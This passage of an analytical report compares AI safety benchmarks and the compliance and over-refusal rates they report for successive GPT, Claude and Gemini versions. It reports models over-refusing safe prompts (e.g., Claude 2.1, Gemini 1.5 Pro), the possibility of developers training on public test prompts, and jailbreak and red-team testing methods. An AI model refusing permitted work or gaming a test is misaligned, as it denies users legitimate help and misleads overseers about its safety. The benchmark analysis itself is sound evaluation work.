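For a true rate of 30%, the fine-tuned Mistral would report about 34% and the HarmBench classifier about 17%. The judge also changes the apparent size of an improvement. For two versions with true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the measured difference is

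$$m_1-m_2=(s+f-1)(p_1-p_2)$$

A true fall of 20 points would appear as about 17 points with the fine-tuned Mistral and about nine with the HarmBench classifier.

The HarmBench classifier can still be a good judge for its own benchmark, where it agreed with human verdicts 93% of the time. The fine-tuned Mistral also had an advantage on SORRY-Bench because its training data included labelled answers to every prompt.

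The calculation assumes that a judge makes errors at the same rate for every model, which is not quite true. At Mistral's average error rate, a model that never complied would score 8.9%, yet Gemini 1.5 scored 7%. Its answers must have been easier to judge than average, perhaps because many were plain refusals. Xie and colleagues also found that the judge could mistake a harmless answer for compliance if it contained bulleted lists, and compliance for a refusal if it contained disclaimers. A new model version could therefore get a different score just because it formats its answers differently.

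Rates from different benchmarks can't be combined into a single trend. GPT-4 0613 complied with 20.9% of direct requests on HarmBench and GPT-4o with 30% on SORRY-Bench, but the difference may have come from the prompts or the judge. Stanford's later HELM runs of HarmBench aren't directly comparable with the original results from Mazeika and colleagues either, because they use a different judge.

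### How OR-Bench works

To measure over-refusal on a large scale, Cui and colleagues needed many safe prompts that a model might mistake for harmful ones. They had Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few restrictions, write 2,000 toxic prompts in each of ten categories, such as deception, privacy and violence. After removing duplicates, they had it rewrite each remaining prompt as five milder ones.

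A panel of three models then voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. If the panel flagged a prompt, another model with no safety moderation answered it. The prompt could still be added to the safe set if the panel judged the answer harmless. This step was meant to keep prompts that merely contained an alarming word.

OR-Bench has a full set of 80,000 safe prompts, a hard set of about 1,000 of these, and a set of about 600 toxic prompts. Cui and colleagues tested 32 models without system prompts. To identify refusals, they searched for refusal phrases in responses to the full set and used GPT-4 as the judge for the two smaller sets.

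OR-Bench's hard set contains prompts that at least three of a group of large models had refused. The group included Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, so their over-refusal rates on the hard set partly reflect how it was built. Cui and colleagues warn that the hard set exaggerates over-refusal and that the full set is closer to normal use.

Some of the "safe" prompts may also deserve a refusal. Cui and colleagues' error estimates suggest that up to about 1.8% of the prompts that pass the panel are toxic. In a set of 80,000, that could be as many as 1,400 prompts, more than the hard set contains. Models would presumably refuse these toxic prompts more often, which would make the prompts more likely to end up in the hard set.

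### Over-refusal and compliance together

| Model | Safe prompts refused, full set | Safe prompts refused, hard set | Toxic prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | 34.7% | 57.4% | 5.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 2.4% | 38.4% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | 0.9% | 12.7% | 37.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | – | 12.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | – | 6.7% | 15.1% |
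| GPT-4o, August 2024 | – | 13.0% | 14.0% |
| Claude 2.1 | 52.9% | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9.0% | 91.0% | 1.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – | 43.8% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 5.2% | 9.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | 88.0% | 0.6% |

Models that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones. Across all the models, the rank correlation between the two was 0.89, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the models identically.

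GPT-3.5 refused fewer safe prompts with each snapshot, but the accompanying rise in toxic prompts answered varied greatly. Between March and June 2023, over-refusal on the full set fell from 34.7% to 2.4%, while the rise in toxic prompts answered was small enough to be chance. By January 2024, over-refusal had fallen by only another 1.5 points, and the model answered nearly five times as many toxic prompts. The later change looks like a poor trade for ordinary users, although the benefit was larger on the hard set.

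Gemini moved the other way. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered only 0.6% of the toxic prompts, compared with about a fifth for Gemini 1.0 Pro, but it also refused 88% of the hard safe prompts, up from 9.7%. If Google had reached the same 0.6% by making the older model refuse more prompts at random, it would have had to refuse 97% of the prompts it previously answered, and would have answered about 2.5% of the hard safe prompts. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 12% of them, so on these prompts it was better than random at telling safe from toxic, but most of the drop in its compliance with toxic prompts came with a similar drop in answers to safe ones.

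Gemini 1.5 Pro's own refusals helped determine which prompts went into the hard set, which makes the change look larger than it was. The direction of the change is still credible, because the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash refused 84.2% of the hard safe prompts and was the only model on SORRY-Bench that refused every request for legal advice. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also one of the models whose votes determined that the prompts were safe, so it may have refused many prompts that it had itself classed as harmless.

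Cui and colleagues contrast Anthropic's claim that Claude 3 over-refuses less with their finding that the Claude 3 models refused more safe prompts than most rivals. Both can be true, because Anthropic was comparing Claude 3 with earlier Claude models. Results on the full set clearly support Anthropic's claim. Claude 2.1 refused 52.9% of the safe prompts and Claude 3 Opus refused 9.0%, while the share of toxic prompts answered rose from zero to 1.9%. Most of this improvement does not show on the hard set, because Opus helped select its prompts. Opus did not help select the toxic prompts, but they came from the same process and are too few to measure such low rates precisely.

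GPT-4o's compliance with toxic prompts was 11.6 percentage points higher than GPT-4 Turbo's, which fits its higher compliance on SORRY-Bench. The largest increase was on sexual prompts, from 7.6% to 46.8%. Some of these prompts ask for advice, which the Model Spec may allow. But compliance rose in nine of the ten categories and was zero for both models in the tenth, self-harm. If sexual prompts make up about a tenth of the toxic set, they account for only about four points of the overall increase, so OpenAI's new policy on adult topics can't explain most of it.

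Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page combines both kinds of error in one score. It uses a released sample of 150 safe and 150 toxic prompts and credits a model for answering the safe ones and refusing the toxic ones. Claude 2.1 scored 50%, the same as a model that refused everything would. The three GPT-3.5 snapshots scored 61%, 83% and 72%, so the June 2023 version had the best balance. Gemini fell from 70% to 65% between 1.0 Pro and 1.5 Pro, a difference that could be chance with 300 prompts. The score weights both kinds of error equally, but someone mainly worried about severe harm would penalise answers to toxic prompts more heavily.

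### Disagreement over GPT-3.5

Between June 2023 and January 2024, GPT-3.5's compliance fell from 27% to 16% on SORRY-Bench but rose from 7.9% to 37.9% on OR-Bench. Both changes are too large to be due to chance. Compliance also rose on HarmBench from June to November 2023, the same months in which it fell most steeply on SORRY-Bench.

System prompts may be part of the reason. Xie and colleagues gave the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models a one-line system prompt telling them to be a helpful assistant, whereas Cui and colleagues gave them none. In a separate experiment, Cui and colleagues told the January 2024 version to be both helpful and safe. Its refusal rate rose by about 35 percentage points on the toxic prompts and about 55 points on the hard safe ones. An instruction to be helpful can also increase refusals without mentioning safety. Xie and colleagues found that one cut the compliance rate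 of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, from 22% to 11%, though it barely affected the larger Llama 3 70B.

The judges also applied different rules: OR-Bench counts any direct attempt to respond as an answer, however inaccurate or irrelevant, whereas SORRY-Bench requires substantial help with the harmful request. If the later GPT-3.5 had replaced some refusals with harmless replies, its compliance would rise on OR-Bench but not on SORRY-Bench. Running both snapshots with and without the system prompt, and scoring the same answers under both rules, would show how much each difference matters. Until then, whether GPT-3.5 seems to have become more or less compliant over this period depends on the test.

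### Coverage of newer models

Neither benchmark's paper reports results for a model released in 2025 or 2026. Xie and colleagues first published SORRY-Bench in June 2024 with 45 topics and 43 models, and the 2025 conference version added OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, both from September 2024. SORRY-Bench's *Paper Overview* still describes that version and lists no later GPT, Claude or Gemini model. Cui and colleagues designed OR-Bench for continual updates, but the newest GPT, Claude and Gemini models in their paper are GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5.

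Rerunning SORRY-Bench on current models might also reveal little. Stanford AIMS lists the human-labelled answers from Xie and colleagues as saturated and OR-Bench's status as unknown.

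## AIR-Bench and HELM Safety leaderboards from 2024 on

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models maintains two leaderboards that include later models than the SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench papers do. Both use HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), the center's open-source software for running the same tests on many models. The AIR-Bench 2024 leaderboard covers requests that governments or AI companies have marked as risky. HELM Safety combines five older tests, including HarmBench.

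### How AIR-Bench works

Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) drew the list of harms in *AIR-Bench 2024* from eight government documents from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They extracted 314 specific risks by hand and sorted them into 45 categories, 16 larger groups and four broad areas. For example, deciding whether someone qualifies for credit is in the automated decision-making category, within the area of system and operational risks. Most benchmarks instead take their list of harms from earlier research or the researchers' own judgement. HarmBench covers only 12 of the 45 categories.

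GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus drafted prompts for each risk, and human reviewers revised them, usually over two or three rounds, until each risk had five to ten prompts. In one prompt, the model plays a bank assistant and must decide on a $50,000 loan given the customer's credit score, income and debts. A GPT-4 model then wrote two variants of each prompt, one in an uncommon dialect and one claiming that some authority supports the request.

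The benchmark has 5,694 prompts, about 18 per risk. Two of every three are rewordings, so there are only about 1,900 distinct requests, or six per risk. Results for single risks are therefore not very reliable. For example, Gemini 1.5 Flash refused every prompt about breaking into networks but only half of those about spear phishing (fraudulent messages aimed at a particular person), and each figure is based on perhaps six distinct requests.

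GPT-4o is also the judge, with separate instructions for each risk. It gives 0 to an answer that helps in detail, even with an ethical disclaimer, and 1 to a refusal. An answer that is ambiguous or doesn't engage with the request gets 0.5. Its scores agreed closely with human scores (kappa = 0.86). The main result is the refusal rate, the share of answers that score 1.

Because of the middle score, subtracting the refusal rate from 100% doesn't give the compliance rate. Zeng and colleagues overlook this when they say that DBRX Instruct, an open model from Databricks that refused 15% of the prompts, gave potentially harmful help nearly 85% of the time. Some of those answers may have been only evasive. The scoring also seems harsh on requests like the loan decision. Zeng and colleagues say they wanted to know whether models add adequate disclaimers to automated decisions, but under their general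 rule a detailed answer with a disclaimer still scores 0.

*AIR-Bench 2024* also groups results by law. On 11 categories that it treats as high-risk or unacceptable under the EU's AI Act, the Claude 3 models refused only about 71% of prompts. The other 29% of answers didn't necessarily break the law, because the Act permits high-risk uses under certain conditions and places its duties on companies.

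*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) credits AIR-Bench with a clear link to real rules, but criticises it for testing models in isolation, with single messages, and for not explaining how a score translates into risk in actual use. The rules can also change while the prompts stay the same. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which was the American source for the list.

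### First AIR-Bench results

Zeng and colleagues tested 22 models in 2024. Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku had the highest refusal rate, 89%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked next after the Claude models.

AIR-Bench's clearest comparison between versions covers four snapshots of GPT-3.5 Turbo, from March 2023 to January 2024. On the categories that OpenAI's policies cover, the average refusal rate fell from above 60% in the older snapshots to below 40% in the newest. HarmBench and OR-Bench also show GPT-3.5 becoming more compliant after June 2023, so SORRY-Bench is the exception among the four benchmarks. But AIR-Bench can't fully settle the disagreement, because a switch from refusals to vague replies, which score 0.5, would also lower the refusal rate.

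Zeng and colleagues link part of the fall to a policy change. OpenAI removed its specific ban on military and warfare uses in January 2024, and the two newest snapshots refused fewer than 10% of prompts in that category. But one of those snapshots dates from November 2023, two months before the change, which makes this explanation less convincing. OpenAI may have relaxed the model's training before it published the new policy, or the two changes may be unrelated.

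None of the models refused many requests for advice in regulated fields such as medicine, finance and law. Even the Claude 3 models refused fewer than 20% of them, although Anthropic's usage policy covers such requests. But a usage policy mostly governs what customers may do with a model, and Anthropic may have wanted Claude to answer these questions while holding customers responsible for how they used the advice.

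Gemini's results include the effect of Google's built-in safety filter, because Zeng and colleagues recorded a refusal whenever the filter blocked a response, without consulting the judge. Filter settings also seem to have varied between runs. In file names published by Stanford's language-processing group (Stanford NLP, 2024), the June 2024 runs of Gemini 1.5 are labeled "safety-default". A July run of Gemini 1.5 Flash in another of the group's directories is labeled "safety-block-none", which suggests that the filter was off.

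### How HELM Safety works

A survey found that, by March 2024, evaluations of leading models had used only 12 of the 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) cite this finding in *HELM Safety* as a reason for a common standard. They ran the same five tests on 24 models.

| Test | What it covers | Prompts at launch |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Requests for specific harmful acts or texts | 321 |
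| SimpleSafetyTests | Short, blunt requests that are obviously unsafe | 100 |
| Anthropic red-team prompts | Messages from people trying to draw harmful answers from Anthropic's early models | 38,961 |
| XSTest | Safe requests that sound dangerous, mixed with unsafe ones | 450 |
| BBQ | Multiple-choice questions that reveal social bias | 58,492 |

Later runs use samples of the two largest sets. Stanford AIMS Lab lists 999 questions for *BBQ* and 995 prompts for *Anthropic Red Team*.

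Each BBQ question describes people from different social groups, first with too little information to answer and then with enough. None of the questions is a harmful request, and the score is the share of correct choices. For the other four tests, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B both rate each answer, and HELM averages their ratings. Kaiyom and colleagues chose these two models partly because others sometimes refused to grade answers. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded only 73% of the HarmBench answers from DBRX, a model that often gave harmful ones.

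All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher means safer. The overall score is the plain average of the five tests.

HELM's HarmBench scores can't be combined with those of Mazeika and colleagues in one series. As Stanford AIMS notes, HELM sends each request directly, whereas the original study wraps requests in attack methods, and HELM uses its own judges instead of the original classifier. The original study also published direct-request rates, but they count compliance differently from HELM's scores. In HELM, an answer can lose part of a point, for instance when the two judges disagree. If a model scores 0.65, at most 35% of its answers can have received the worst possible score, but more than 35% may have been harmful to some degree, so the score can't be read as a 35% compliance rate.

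Kaiyom and colleagues also tested nine models with added text that researchers had optimised to act as a jailbreak. HarmBench scores fell by 26% on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell by 10%, while the score of the January 2024 snapshot of GPT-3.5 fell by 56%. The leaderboard's average excludes these results.

### Scores by version

The 2024 HarmBench scores below come from Kaiyom and colleagues, and the 2024 AIR-Bench scores from Zeng and colleagues. The 2024 figures for system and operational risks are from a chart whose labels appear to give each model's average in that area. The 2025 scores are from a snapshot of both leaderboards by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. "Reversal" marks a score lower than that of the previous version listed in the same column.

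| GPT model | HarmBench (HELM) | AIR-Bench, all risks | AIR-Bench, system and operational risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | – | – | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | 0.633 | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 0.898 | – | 0.55 (reversal) |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 0.829 (reversal) | – | – |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

| Claude model | HarmBench (HELM) | AIR-Bench, all risks | AIR-Bench, system and operational risks |
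|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, February 2024 | – | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 0.913 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 0.981 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 0.92 (reversal) | 0.90 | 0.81 |

| Gemini model | HarmBench (HELM) | AIR-Bench, all risks | AIR-Bench, system and operational risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2024 | – | – | 0.76 |
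| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.64 (reversal) |

(Haiku is a smaller model sold alongside Sonnet, so the lower figure for Haiku on system and operational risks is not a reversal.)

The usual formula for the standard error gives an upper limit when answers can earn partial credit, because partial scores vary less than all-or-nothing ones with the same average. For the drop from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o on HarmBench, with 321 prompts each, it gives

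$$SE \le \sqrt{\frac{0.898\times0.102+0.829\times0.171}{321}}\approx 0.027$$

The drop of 0.069 is at least 2.5 times as large, so it is probably real. It is also consistent with OR-Bench, where GPT-4o answered more toxic prompts than GPT-4 Turbo. But with the jailbreak text added, GPT-4o scored slightly higher than GPT-4 Turbo (0.622 against 0.602), so GPT-4o was worse only on plain requests.

Claude's HarmBench score fell by more than three standard errors, but the 2024 and 2025 runs may not have been identical. HELM Safety launched with 321 HarmBench prompts, while the later release that Stanford AIMS describes has 400, and the extra prompts could have been harder for Claude. On AIR-Bench, Claude's overall score barely changed between the 2024 models and Sonnet 4.5, although its score on system and operational risks rose.

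The AIR-Bench reversal for GPT-4 Turbo could easily be chance, since the area has only around 230 distinct requests. Gemini's 12-point fall is less likely to be chance. But the older model's score includes any responses that the filter blocked, so if Stanford ran Gemini 2.5 Pro with the filter off, part of the fall would come from the test settings.

The tables skip many versions. Stanford AIMS has released the individual HarmBench answers of 81 models, which would allow a series with fewer gaps and paired tests.

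### The November 2025 snapshot

The institute collected these HELM Safety scores on 3 November 2025, from a release dated 2 October.

| Test | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Anthropic red-team prompts | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| XSTest | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| BBQ | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

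Gemini has the best score of the three on the red-team prompts and by far the worst on HarmBench. A likely reason is that the red-team prompts are easier to answer harmlessly. Kaiyom and colleagues give the example of someone asking whether it is better to rob a shop in the morning or at night, which a model can deflect politely. A typical HarmBench request is for a finished product, such as a manipulative email to a named person, so the model has to either comply or refuse.

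Averaging the five tests shrinks the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini from 33 points to 7. Without HarmBench, all three models would average 0.98. The other four tests, which make up 80% of the overall score, therefore give almost no information about which of these models is safer. xAI's Grok 4 scored only 0.40 on HarmBench but still averaged 0.84.

The Future of Life Institute collected AIR-Bench scores on the same day.

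| Area | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and operational risks | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Content safety | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Societal risks | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Legal and rights-related risks | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Average | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

GPT-5 leads on the average but scores five points below Claude on content safety, which covers violence, hate, sexual content, self-harm and harm to children. This gap is probably not due to chance, since it is about 2.2 standard errors even if each request and its rewordings count only once. The two-point gap on societal risks could be chance. Zeng and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT models refused relatively few requests to depict violence, and OpenAI's published rules at the time allowed some discussion of adult topics. GPT-5's lower score could therefore partly reflect OpenAI's policy, but the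 area average doesn't show how much comes from permitted topics and how much from mistakes.

GPT-5's overall lead depends on how one weights the areas. The published averages match a plain mean of the four areas, which gives system and operational risks a quarter of the weight even though that area contains only 38 of the 314 risks. Weighting each area by its number of risks gives GPT-5

$$\frac{38(0.98)+79(0.83)+52(0.95)+145(0.95)}{314}\approx 0.92$$

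and the same calculation for Claude also gives 0.92. Gemini remains well behind, at 0.77.

The 0.98 for GPT-5 on system and operational risks is also hard to interpret. This area includes requests for advice in regulated fields, which none of the 2024 models refused often, and for automated decisions, which most of them made. GPT-5 must therefore have declined nearly all such requests or answered them in a way that the judge counted as declining. If it refused, many users would call that over-refusal. The score could also come from a technical fault. The original AIR-Bench runs cut answers off at 512 tokens, and if the same limit applied to GPT-5, the model could have used all of them on reasoning and returned nothing, which a judge might count as a refusal. Reading the answers would show which explanation is right.

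### How far Google's account explains Gemini's scores

Google says in *Gemini 2.5* that it made the 2.5 models more willing to engage because the safer 2.0 models had over-refused. It says that nearly all the losses on its automated safety tests were false alarms or not egregious, and that the 2.5 models kept "robust safety metrics" while becoming much more helpful and lecturing users less.

The outside scores support part of this. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the best XSTest score of the three models, which is consistent with it rarely mistaking a safe request for a dangerous one. AIR-Bench also includes many requests that a reasonable developer might want its model to answer, and Gemini 2.5 Pro does worst in the area that includes advice and loan decisions. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had the highest score of any model in that area in 2024, refused 88% of the hard safe prompts on OR-Bench. If Google corrected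 that excessive caution, it should have expected a lower AIR-Bench score.

Greater willingness to engage with borderline requests is a much weaker explanation for Gemini's HarmBench score. Mazeika and colleagues tried to remove dual-use requests from the benchmark, so there should be few prompts on which helping is the better answer. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did far better on HarmBench while scoring only two or three points below Gemini on XSTest, which tests whether models answer safe requests. If XSTest is a fair measure of over-refusal, Google could have made Gemini much stricter on HarmBench without making it much less useful.

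False alarms by the judges seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between Gemini's low score and Claude's 0.92. More than three-quarters of the points Gemini lost would have to be errors, and the same judges deducted only two points in total from GPT-5. This comparison is not conclusive, because plain refusals are easy to judge correctly. If GPT-5 refused nearly everything while Gemini often gave careful, harmless replies, the judges would have had far more chances to make mistakes with Gemini.

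Copyright prompts may account for some of the loss. HELM's later release has 400 HarmBench prompts, which matches the number of text behaviours in the original, and a quarter of those behaviours ask for copyrighted books or lyrics. HELM's judges rate general harmfulness instead of checking for the copyrighted text, so they might penalise an imitation that the original test would not have counted. Even if Gemini scored zero on all of these prompts, which seems unlikely, that would explain only 25 of the 35 points it lost.

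Google's finding that most losses were "not egregious" is easier to reconcile with HELM, since many of the answers behind a score of 0.65 could have been only mildly harmful. But Google's staff read answers from the company's own tests, and the failures on HarmBench may not have been as mild. To find out, someone outside Google would need to read Gemini's HarmBench answers and sort them by severity.

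The leaderboard scores above include no Gemini 2.0 models, so they can't test Google's claim that 2.0 was safer than 1.5. They suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with more harmful requests than its main rivals. In late 2025, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported a separate comparison in which Gemini 3 Pro trailed other leading models on safety and Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first, although safety there may cover more than harmful requests.

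### Saturation and public prompts

When they launched HELM Safety, Kaiyom and colleagues warned that the top models' high scores pointed to saturation. Stanford AIMS now marks HELM's runs of HarmBench, the red-team prompts and SimpleSafetyTests as saturated, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* marks that test as saturated too. HarmBench scores still separate Gemini and Grok from the leaders, so its label must refer to the very top of the ranking.

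Stanford AIMS analyses the HarmBench answers with a Rasch model, a standard tool for analysing exams. It gives each model a level $\theta$, here its general tendency to answer safely, and each prompt a difficulty $z$. The probability of a safe answer is then

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-z)}}$$

In this statistical model, the information an answer gives about $\theta$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the language model's probability of success on the prompt. This product is 0.25 when success and failure are equally likely, but only about 0.02 when the language model succeeds 98% of the time. For a model like GPT-5, 400 prompts of the second kind would give only about as much information as 31 well-chosen ones. One of the 81 models received the same verdict on every HarmBench prompt, so the analysis can't assign it a finite level.

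Tests that use blunt requests are the first to stop distinguishing between models. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo already refused 99 of the 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests. The exception was a request for an email asking strangers for money.

Saturation could mean that models have become safer or that they have been trained on the test material. The prompts for all these benchmarks are public, and Zeng and colleagues also publish the models' answers and the judge's reasons for its scores. A developer could train on this material deliberately or collect it by accident with other web text. The new version would then refuse the published prompts more reliably without becoming better at refusing new ones. But publication also lets anyone check the scores and look for errors by the judges.

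The leaderboards can't show how much models have learned the test prompts. The oldest and bluntest tests have the highest scores, which fits that explanation, but blunt requests are also the easiest to recognise as harmful. A better check would be to write new prompts for the same risks, keep them private, and see whether models that do well on the public set do equally well on the private one. A model snapshot from before the benchmark's publication could serve as a control, because it can't have been trained on the published prompts.

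Training on public prompts would normally raise a newer model's score, so it could exaggerate GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4o on HarmBench. It is unlikely to have caused Claude's drop from 0.981 to 0.92 or Gemini's low score.

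## Tests on weapons, crime and security in 2025

Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. That year, outside testers wrote disguised requests about weapons, terrorism and organised crime, which are harder to recognise as harmful than the blunt requests on the leaderboards. Compliance varies far more between successive versions of Claude on these requests than on the direct requests in Anthropic's own tests.

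### The developers' figures

For Claude 4, Anthropic ran tens of thousands of simple prompts in several languages that clearly violated its usage policy. An automated grader decided whether each response was harmful. Anthropic used a similar number of safe prompts on sensitive topics to measure over-refusal. It also ran StrongREJECT, an academic jailbreak benchmark, in which an attacking model tried various techniques on each harmful request. The last column below gives the share of requests for which at least one jailbreak worked. Those figures are for models without extended thinking, which lets Claude reason for longer before answering.

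| Model | Harmful responses to direct requests | Safe requests refused | Requests with a successful jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.04% | 0.45% | 31.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.01% | 0.23% | 6.71% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.57% | 0.07% | 18.21% |

On direct requests, Sonnet 4 did no better than its predecessor and Opus 4 did slightly worse. Anthropic attributed this partly to Opus 4's greater ability in biology. It released Opus 4 with extra safeguards aimed mainly at biological weapons. When it reran the biology prompts with them, the safeguards blocked every harmful response, which lowered Opus 4's overall rate of harmful responses to 1.24%.

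The jailbreak success rate against Sonnet fell by nearly four-fifths, and by about as much with extended thinking on (from 10.2% to 2.2%). The direct-request test, by contrast, had little room to show an improvement because Claude 3.7 Sonnet already refused almost every such request.

Rates this low also depend heavily on the choice of prompts. When Anthropic released Opus 4.1, it updated some of the prompts and ran them only in English. Opus 4's rate of harmful responses rose from 1.57% to 2.73%, a larger change than the difference between any two models in the table. The reported rate was 1.24% for Opus 4.1 and 0.22% for Opus 4.5.

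OpenAI used a harder test for GPT-5, called Production Benchmarks. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its conversations resemble real use more closely than those in OpenAI's older test, and many run over several turns. The score is the share of outputs that do not break the relevant policy, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card*. The table shows failure rates calculated from the scores in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.1. The Thinking models reason before they answer, and GPT-5 Instant was ChatGPT's default model.

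| Category | GPT-5 Instant, August | GPT-5 Instant, October | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit, violent | 21.7% | 13.8% | 8.2% | 4.6% | 6.6% |
| Illicit, non-violent | 30.0% | 19.3% | 14.7% | 13.5% | 14.0% |
| Extremism | 7.8% | 2.2% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Hate | 26.0% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 11.7% | 16.1% |
| Harassment | 31.7% | 25.5% | 16.4% | 18.5% | 25.3% |

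The Instant model improved a great deal between August and GPT-5.1, while the Thinking model got slightly worse in at least seven categories. Some of these changes may be due to chance. Every model's score on personal data, for example, is either 0.966 or 1.000, which would fit a set of only 29 conversations with one failure or none. Still, OpenAI's own figures don't show a uniform decline in compliance from one version to the next.

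OpenAI also said that GPT-5 resisted misuse substantially better than its earlier models, and credited part of the gain to a new method called safe-completion training. This method trains a model to help as much as it safely can, whereas the older one trained it either to comply or to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares GPT-5 Thinking with o3, an earlier reasoning model trained with the older method. Because those models differ in many other ways, the paper also compares two models that differ only in their safety training. It reports similar patterns in both comparisons, so the new training probably accounts for some of the change.

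Safe completions make compliance harder to score. An answer may cover a dangerous topic at length without giving any dangerous detail. A judge that checks only for refusals would count that answer as compliance, so testers need to check what it contains.

### How FORTRESS works

Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, built the *FORTRESS* benchmark. Its public set has 500 harmful prompts: 180 on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 132 on political violence and terrorism, and 188 on fraud and other crime. The benchmark leaves out hacking, partly because it is hard to say objectively which answers are dangerous.

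Red teamers, who attack models to find their weaknesses, wrote the FORTRESS prompts between 24 March and 18 April 2025 while probing models from several developers. Each prompt is a single message that uses a tactic to get past a model's refusals, so FORTRESS measures resistance to jailbreaks, not compliance with direct requests.

For every prompt, the red teamers also wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about the answer. A question might ask whether the answer names specific materials for a weapon. The questions are meant to pick out help that goes beyond what someone could easily find elsewhere. Three models (o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) answer each question, and the majority decides. If $y_i$ of the $m_i$ questions for prompt $i$ get a "yes", the average risk score over $N$ prompts is

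$$ARS = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{y_i}{m_i}$$

An answer that gets two "yes" verdicts out of five contributes a score of 40. The panel agreed with human judges on 89% of verdicts.

A FORTRESS risk score of 25 could mean that a model complied fully with a quarter of the prompts or that it gave a quarter of the dangerous content on every prompt, so, like HELM's partial scores, it isn't a compliance rate. Unlike HarmBench, FORTRESS partly measures skill, so a more capable successor could score higher without being more willing to help.

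Each harmful prompt has a safe counterpart on a similar topic. For example, a request for a plan to repeat a historical crime is paired with a request for an account of the crime. GPT-4o mini classifies whether the model refused, and the over-refusal score is the share of safe prompts refused.

FORTRESS draws its topics from American and international law. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) extends the method to Korean. Its 1,235 tasks are designed to separate the effect of the language from the effect of the country in which a request is set.

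### FORTRESS scores by version

These scores come from the leaderboard in Scale AI's *Fortress*, last updated in September 2025. The two Gemini 2.5 Pro entries are different snapshots of the same model.

| Model | Risk score | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0 ± 2.3 | 21.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.0 ± 3.4 | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.4 ± 3.1 | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 27.6 ± 3.2 | 2.5% |
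| GPT-4o | 47.2 ± 3.4 | 1.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0 ± 3.5 | 2.9% |
| o1 | 19.4 ± 2.9 | 5.1% |
| o3 | 16.0 ± 2.7 | 7.4% |
| o3-mini | 30.1 ± 3.3 | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 21.5 ± 3.1 | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 53.9 ± 3.2 | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 54.9 ± 3.6 | 1.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | 61.7 ± 3.4 | 1.6% |

Scale AI's description is inconsistent about whether these scores include its private prompts. GPT-4o's over-refusal score of 1.68% suggests that they do, because it fits 17 refusals out of the full 1,010 prompts. With 500 prompts, every score would be a multiple of 0.2 points. Knight and colleagues used only the public prompts, and most of their risk scores are a few points higher (such as 50.3 for GPT-4o), so the two sets of scores shouldn't be mixed.

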